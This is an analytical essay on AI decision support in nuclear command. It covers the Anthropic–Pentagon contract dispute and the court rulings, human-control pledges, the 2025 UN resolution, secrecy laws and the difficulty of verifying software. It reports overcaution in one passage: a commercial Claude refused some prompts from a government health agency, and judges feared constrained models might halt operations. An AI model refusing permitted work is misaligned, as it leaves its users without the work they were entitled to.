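In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that in early December Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the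 company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) places the discussion in January and describes an intercontinental missile. In both accounts, officials were offended by Amodei's supposed reply that the Pentagon could contact Anthropic and sort it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. Nobody has published a recording or transcript, so it isn't possible to say who is right.

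It was also an odd question to ask about a language model. Claude might help operators make sense of reports, but it would be a strange choice for guiding an interceptor, which has to react in fractions of a second. The question was more useful as a test of who would be in charge.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's final terms on 26 February. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and two courts have since reached opposite decisions.

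| | Designation under the older procurement law | Designation under the 2018 supply-chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reasoning | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | The company's control over how Claude behaves was a risk, whatever its motives |
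| Position in November 2026 | Set aside, with appeals possible | In force, with a request for a rehearing pending |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse was writing. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

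Judges in Washington worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A deliberate shutdown looks unlikely, because the district court found that Anthropic had no backdoor into the deployed model, couldn't see how the military used it, and had no technical way to enforce its contract terms. But a model can also refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the government's disease-control agency, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. A nuclear staff would need to find such refusals before a crisis.

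The appeals court answered the point about backdoors differently. It said that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Regular updates make sense for most military software, but a certified nuclear adviser would probably have to stay unchanged for years, because every update would reopen the question of whether it was safe. Freezing it would also protect the Pentagon from unwanted changes by the supplier, but the adviser would fall further behind the best available models each year, and perhaps behind whatever an opponent was using.

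Supplier terms are a weak barrier to nuclear decision support. Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions mentions it, and software that advises a human planner doesn't obviously count as autonomous warfare. Other companies are also willing to sell. By February 2026, officials said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had also signed a deal for classified systems.

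The argument over who should set the limits would remain even if the barrier disappeared. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that a company embedded in military systems shouldn't have "a private veto over lawful operations". That objection is reasonable if a supplier interferes during a crisis, but less convincing if it states beforehand what its product can't do reliably, which is how Amodei described the limit on autonomous weapons. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. If that risk makes companies reluctant to admit weaknesses, nuclear staffs will know less about the tools they buy.

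### What an opponent might see

A government could build a tool to slow a crisis down, but its opponent might see it as preparation for a faster attack, because the two purposes need much of the same software. A program that predicts how Russia would react to a strike could give a president reason not to order it, or help planners find the strike Russia would be least likely to retaliate against. A program that tracks Chinese missile launchers could show that they aren't preparing to fire, or provide their locations for an attack.

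The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI able to track another country's nuclear forces could set off an arms race. It also notes that states may have no way to verify each other's claims about human control. States can use satellites to count silos, but satellite images can't show what a program is for.

No government is known to have given up a nuclear decision tool because of how a rival might react, and fear of falling behind is probably a stronger reason to build one. Governments could reduce the risk by choosing tools that are of little use for attack, such as those that check a warning against independent sensors, and by telling opponents about them. The United States and the Soviet Union set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987 to exchange information, but Hays finds that many such arrangements had withered by the 2000s.

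### Safeguards or obstacles?

Supporters of AI advice can argue that these barriers preserve a system that is already dangerous. Tired officers misread screens, advisers tell leaders what they want to hear, and false alarms have put bomber crews on alert. If a tool could reduce those errors, delaying it would prolong the danger. Peters takes this view, calling it irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts an opponent better than people do.

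One argument for keeping the barriers is that experiments so far don't show that current models improve nuclear decisions, and bad advice from one could do irreversible harm in the first real crisis. Hayes also warns of false precision. He argues that STRATCOM's existing reliability figures may already give commanders an illusion of control and make a president more inclined to act. AI-generated percentages could have the same effect.

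Whether delay is worthwhile depends on how sure officials are that the tool works and on what they learn while they wait. Suppose a tool would either lower or raise the yearly risk of nuclear war by the same amount, and five years of testing would show which. Over 30 years, a government that adopts the tool at once gets 30 years of benefit or 30 years of harm. A government that tests first gets 25 years of benefit if the tool is good and no harm if it is bad. If q is the chance that the tool is good, the two policies have the same expected net benefit when 30q − 30(1 − q) = 25q, so testing first is better if q is below 6/7, or about 86%.

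Testing first is better when confidence in the tool is below 86%, and nothing published comes close to justifying that much confidence in a language model as a nuclear adviser. The example assumes a perfect test. It also assumes that nobody would notice and withdraw a bad tool, which is plausible only because nuclear crises are so rare. If the five years pass while offices argue about who should pay, the delay has no benefit because nobody learns anything from it.

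On this reasoning, certification and the demand for relevant data are mostly useful safeguards, because they force developers to answer the question that matters, even though it is poorly framed in the present rules. The skills gap does little good, since people who don't understand a tool are as likely to approve a bad one as to reject a good one. Old equipment and divided responsibility hinder good and bad tools alike, but they also keep sensors, assessments and strike planning separate. A reform that made AI easier to install could remove that protection by mistake.

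The barriers also apply unevenly. An official tool for STRATCOM would face years of tests and approvals, while an adviser with access to GenAI.mil could ask a commercial model about Russian intentions today. If the formal route is too slow, people who want help in a crisis may turn to software that nobody has tested for that use. Shanahan's proposed disclosure rule would cover such use, and it could take effect before the rest of the system is modernised.

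## What governments have promised and what they disclose

No nuclear-armed state is known to have adopted a disclosure rule like the one Shanahan proposes. Several have promised that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons, but those promises do not rule out using software for advice. Governments disclose much less about the tools. Even in the United States, which publishes the most, the main transparency laws exempt nuclear command.

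### What the promises cover

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, undertaking to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This is a political commitment that no court can enforce. Shanahan points out that the paper doesn't mention AI, so the promise applies whatever the technology. He also reports that the State Department put the same words into its first draft of an international declaration on military AI. The published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so endorsing it doesn't commit a country to the nuclear promise.

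On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement doesn't cover the warnings and advice that come before the decision. It is also non-binding, so Biden's successor, who took office two months later, is not obliged to honour it. Neither government is known to have withdrawn it.

In October 2024 the Biden White House also issued a framework for AI in national security, which forbade agencies to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. As an instruction to officials, it had more force inside the government than a diplomatic statement. Its present status is uncertain, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to it and ordered a review of the policies that followed from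 that order. The promise lasted at least until that March, when General Cotton repeated it to the Senate.

In Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's main sentence, which includes among these safeguards the checks that an order is authentic and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The sentence mentions executing the President's decisions but not informing them.

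Section 1638 is also weaker than it sounds. Its official title, as recorded by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, begins "Sense of Congress", a form that Congress uses to express a view and that normally creates no duty a court could enforce. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a press release from Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, overstates its effect by claiming that it "ensures" AI will strengthen human decisions. The release also says that the policy allows AI in strategic communications and early warning, and early warning is where AI could most directly affect what a president believes.

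Later legislation has mostly dealt with AI across the armed forces. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 has a separate subtitle on AI (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act. Many are meant to speed up adoption, while others require standards and policies. One creates an AI Futures Steering Committee, through which senior Pentagon officials will write policy on evaluating AI, among other things. That policy could eventually cover an AI tool that advises on nuclear decisions. No later act is known to have repealed Section 1638.

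A Senate bill, S. 4113, would go further by prohibiting the Pentagon from using AI to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The bill would also declare that the department must "aggressively adopt" AI.

These texts restrict advice very little, as two hypothetical cases show. In case A, a language model drafts three strike options, and an officer reads them and passes them to the president. In case B, the model sends the options straight to the president, who chooses one.

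| Text | Force | Does it allow case A? | Does it allow case B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint promise of 2022 | Political | Yes | Probably not |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Political | Yes | Yes |
| White House framework, 2024 | Instruction to agencies, now of uncertain status | Yes | Probably not |
| Section 1638 | Law, but only a statement of policy | Yes | Yes |
| S. 4113 | Binding if Congress passes it | Yes | Yes |

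The quoted commitments set no standard for how carefully the officer in case A must read the options, and they don't require anyone to tell the president that a machine wrote the draft. Governments can also easily promise not to let a machine decide on a launch, because none publicly argues for doing so. Promising to limit AI advice would be harder, since the Pentagon, at least, openly wants AI to speed up its decisions.

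### The vote at the United Nations

In 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, the General Assembly's first on the subject. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, as Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it:

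- **Against:** the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea
- **Abstained:** China, India and Pakistan

Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic cast the other three votes against, according to a United Nations press release.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for human "control and oversight" over all nuclear command, control and communications. This covers more than the Biden–Xi statement because it includes the systems that warn and advise. The resolution also urges the "nuclear-weapon States" to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell relevant forums how they put those policies into practice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty uses "nuclear-weapon States" to mean only the United States, Russia, China, Britain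 and France, so a strict reading could exclude the other four nuclear-armed states from this request.

The resolution isn't binding. It asks states to report voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so a government could comply by publishing one sentence about human control, as most have already done.

The governments that voted against the resolution gave reasons other than support for automated launch, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia argued that the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan said the resolution overlooked some risks outside nuclear command, as well as differences in how states manage these systems and what they disclose about them.

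The Western objection helps show whether governments want such tools. British ministers avoid saying whether AI has any role in nuclear command, and French officials have rarely discussed the subject in public. Yet both governments told the United Nations, if RSIS's paraphrase is accurate, that AI could benefit nuclear command systems. They were expressing interest in AI, but possibly for cybersecurity or maintenance, and the statement doesn't show that either government is building a decision-support tool.

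The resolution attributes the 2022 promise to France and Britain and mentions the United States only alongside China, for the Biden–Xi statement. This leaves the American position less clear than it was in 2022, but it doesn't prove that Washington has dropped the promise, since diplomats may have just drawn on the most recent statements.

The United States has become more hostile to international rules on military AI in general. It voted for a broad UN resolution in 2024, then voted against a similar one in 2025. According to Klare, the American delegation feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control." The 2025 resolution passed the committee by 166 votes to 5 and set up a three-day exchange of views in 2026. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe the recent UN discussions as a new forum for international norms. But because these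 discussions cover every military use of AI, they may not spend long on AI advice in nuclear crises.

RSIS considers the nuclear resolution a significant step because it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda, including for the 2026 session. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* calls it a cautious move limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. ORF's view fits the record better so far, since no nuclear-armed state is known to have responded to the resolution with a new policy on AI advice.

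### Talks among the nuclear powers

The five recognised nuclear powers had an obvious opportunity to say more at the 2026 NPT review conference. The conference ended without an agreed document and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, had expired that February.

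States without nuclear weapons have continued to press nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called for this and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

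The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reported consultations among the nuclear powers in November, and its *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported in December that three-way talks were planned. Risk reduction could include AI, but it also includes older measures such as hotlines and advance notice of missile tests. For now, the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in 2024 is the most specific known understanding between Washington and Beijing on AI and nuclear weapons.

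Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful. Its *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreement may be easier on AI in nuclear weapons than on other questions about either AI or nuclear weapons. The centre has started a project to find measures that both China and the United States might accept. The two governments did agree on human control when they were agreeing on very little else, but they may have done so because the statement required neither of them to change anything.

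### What American records reveal

American posture statements are the best public guide to what military leaders want from AI, but they rarely connect a tool with a task. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball published by the Arms Control Association, which he directs, quotes more of the March 2026 passage in which Admiral Correll called AI "integral". Correll wrote that AI enables "the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams". This is a little more informative than "integral", but it could describe missile warning or logistics.

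Published budgets reveal much more about weapons than about software. FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reports that Congress authorised $210 million for a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, although the Pentagon had requested no discretionary funding for it that year. Congress also brought the missile's deployment forward by two years. That dispute can be followed in public documents. Northrop Grumman's filter for false missile tracks had a budget of about $5.4 million and became public only through the Space Force's internal competition. A nuclear planning aid of similar cost could easily be funded within a larger budget line, without an entry of its own.

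Audits by GAO, Congress's watchdog, can expose late or badly managed programmes, as its reports on missile-warning satellites and the Pentagon's data-sharing effort did. But an audit usually starts from a programme that already has a name and a budget, and GAO puts classified findings in restricted reports. What open hearings reveal depends on what legislators ask. The senators who questioned Correll about nuclear command in 2025 didn't ask about AI, though they could ask the next nominee. That nominee might offer to answer the senators in a closed session, in which case the public would learn almost nothing.

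Since a 2020 executive order, American civilian agencies have had to publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. The rules exempt the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. They also exempt "national security systems", which by law include systems for the command and control of military forces. Both exemptions would therefore cover an AI tool for advising leaders in a nuclear crisis. The 2024 framework required national security agencies to inventory their high-impact uses too, but those inventories were meant for officials, so the public might have learned nothing even if every agency had complied.

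### Which exemptions cover nuclear systems

The American Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but it has nine exemptions. The first protects properly classified defence information. The third protects information that another law requires agencies to withhold. One such law, the Atomic Energy Act, covers the design of nuclear weapons and much about their military use. Officials can also use the "mosaic" theory to withhold facts that are harmless individually but could be revealing when combined, as STRATCOM did with its testing instruction.

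Agencies may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when the answer itself would be secret. A journalist who asked for contracts to add AI to ISPAN, STRATCOM's war-planning system, might get this reply whether or not any existed, so the reply would not be evidence either way.

Older programs are somewhat easier to research, because most classified American records become due for automatic declassification after 25 years. Agencies can still withhold war plans that remain in effect, and material under the Atomic Energy Act follows separate rules. Records of the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, the Cold War attempt to use AI for nuclear targeting, are now more than 25 years old, so historians might eventually find out from them whether the software worked.

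Other countries' laws protect secrecy at least as strongly. Britain exempts information whose release would harm defence or national security, though in most cases officials must also weigh the public interest. They may also refuse to confirm or deny that they hold the information. French law permanently closes archives that could help someone design, make, use or locate nuclear weapons. India exempts Strategic Forces Command from its right-to-information law, except for information about alleged corruption or human-rights abuses. In Russia, China and North Korea, outsiders have no realistic way to force the release of such records.

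The table compares what outsiders can learn about each state.

| State | Official position on human control | Public material on military AI | What the government discloses about nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human in the loop for "informing and executing" | Budgets, solicitations, contracts, audits and testimony | Structure, some equipment and a few released instructions |
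| Britain | "Human political control", plus the 2022 joint promise | Strategy papers and an investment plan with costs | Who decides; ministers decline to discuss details |
| France | The 2022 joint promise | Defence strategies and a public AI agency | Who decides; very little on AI |
| Russia | General support for human oversight | Military journals and leaked or searchable purchase records | Published doctrine, with no details of AI |
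| China | Human control over the decision, agreed with the United States | Technical papers and procurement notices, some no longer online | General remarks in white papers |
| India | Humans would take the decision to use nuclear weapons | Officers' briefings and company agreements | The command structure, from a 2003 statement |
| Pakistan | "Meaningful human control" over nuclear use | A national AI policy and statements to the United Nations | The command structure, with little on how it works |
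| Israel | None | Press investigations and military denials | Nothing, since it doesn't admit to having the weapons |
| North Korea | A law that gives Kim Jong Un the decision, with no known promise about AI | Scientific papers and state media | The law and reports of drills |

The table measures openness, which is a poor guide to how much AI each state uses. The United States may look furthest ahead partly because its companies issue press releases and its generals testify. Outsiders know about China's decision-support software mostly from purchase notices that the PLA published for suppliers, and about Israel's targeting tools mostly from leaks. Neither government meant to inform the public, and either source could disappear.

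### Proposals for more openness

The simplest proposal is for governments to declare more. Shanahan wants leaders of nuclear states to affirm human oversight in all aspects of nuclear use, and suggests discussing AI in official talks and unofficial ones between experts. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn this broad principle into "operational safeguards". A useful declaration would name specific steps. A government could state, for example, that it processes satellite and radar warnings with separate software, that an officer can always see the original readings, and that staff label any AI-written assessment before it reaches a leader. Each of these steps would restrict AI's role in advising leaders, which existing promises hardly do.

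*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, makes the more demanding proposal that every nuclear-armed state carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These reviews are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how a country's nuclear systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In the United States, a commission under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick examined safeguards against such use in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered a new review in the defence act for 2022.

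The Initiative argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Its strongest point is that intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting also need attention, because a promise about the launch decision doesn't cover them. During an exercise, a review team could feed one false missile report into the system and follow it through every piece of software between the sensor and the president. The team could then record who noticed the mistake and when, which no declaration would reveal.

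The Initiative is less convincing when it calls AI's role in nuclear operations "an emerging reality", since its examples of AI in use come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. Missile-warning software in Colorado partly supports the claim, but no comparable evidence exists for AI that advises leaders. The case for reviews doesn't depend on this claim, because systems are easier to change before staff rely on them.

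A fail-safe review would also improve safety more than openness. Its findings would amount to a list of weaknesses, so most of them would have to stay secret. A government could still publish when the review took place, whether the reviewers were independent, which types of AI they examined and what share of their recommendations it accepted. Rivals would learn little they could exploit from this, but they also couldn't tell whether the review was serious or superficial.

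### The case for secrecy

Officials have good reasons to resist some of these proposals. An opponent who knows that a warning centre uses machine learning on infrared images can work on decoys to fool it. If the opponent knows which reports feed a forecasting tool, it can plant false ones, much as American agencies may have fed alarming material into the KGB's RYAN reporting. Even knowing only that leaders rely heavily on one program would help an attacker decide where to concentrate.

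Uncertainty can also support deterrence. Podvig suspects that Russia's doctrine is vague about launch on warning for this reason, and a state with a small arsenal might worry that admitting its warning system is slow or unreliable would invite attack. Pakistan's complaint about differing disclosure practices reflects a related problem. Requiring every state to disclose the same things harms a state that survives by hiding its forces more than it harms one with submarines that nobody can find.

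Governments might also comply unequally. If the United States published a list of its tools and Russia published only a sentence about its own, American officials could fairly say that they had helped Russian planners and learned nothing in return.

These arguments are strong against releasing source code, training data or test failures, but much weaker against stating general rules. The United States has long acknowledged that it wants two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, and knowing this doesn't help an enemy deceive either one. If anything, it reassures other governments that one faulty satellite won't start a war. SciTec has announced that its missile-warning software contains machine learning, with no apparent objection from the Space Force. Secrecy also carries a risk, because governments that can't see a rival's tools may assume the worst and build their own. Declaring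 what the tools do and what procedures govern them seems worth the small risk, provided nobody treats the declaration as proof.

### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

Arms control treaties have worked best for large objects. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Each side could count silos and submarines by satellite, and inspectors could check how many warheads a chosen missile carried. Cheating required factories, trucks and months of work, any of which the other side might detect.

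Random inspection is effective against that kind of cheating. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly puts too many warheads on 40 of them. If inspectors choose ten missiles at random, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.9^10). A second round raises the chance to about 88%. The violations remain in place unless the country does a lot of visible work to hide them.

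If a treaty banned AI that recommends nuclear strikes, even many inspections of command-post computers might find nothing. The host government could delete the program before inspectors arrived and copy it back after they left, or run it in a building that isn't on the inspection list.

Cryptography solves a small part of this. A program can reduce any file to a short string, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the file. The host could declare the hash of its approved software, and inspectors could recompute it on the machine they are inspecting. A match would show that the file is the one the host declared, but it wouldn't rule out other software or show what the approved file does in untested circumstances.

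Language models make verification even harder because their use depends on what people ask them. The same model can summarise a budget or rank targets without being changed, so inspectors would need to see users' instructions and the records of past answers to know how it was used. In a nuclear headquarters, those would be among the country's most secret documents. Inspectors would also learn from these documents how to manipulate the system, so the host would have good reason to keep them out even if it was complying.

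Promises about AI's role in launching nuclear weapons are somewhat easier to check than promises about its role in advising leaders. A launch order has to pass through physical equipment, so a government could show inspectors a switch that only a person can turn, though it might also have built a way to bypass it. Advice can reach a president on a screen, in a printed memo or through an aide's spoken summary, any of which may show no sign that software was involved.

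States could still learn something from each other's behaviour. Without seeing any code, observers at a joint exercise could watch how officers handled a false alarm about an attack by a fictional third country, whether they called a separate sensor site, and what they did when the software's output contradicted the radar crew's report. The hosts might perform better for visitors than they would in a real crisis, but staff who had never practised questioning their software would find it hard to fake doing so.
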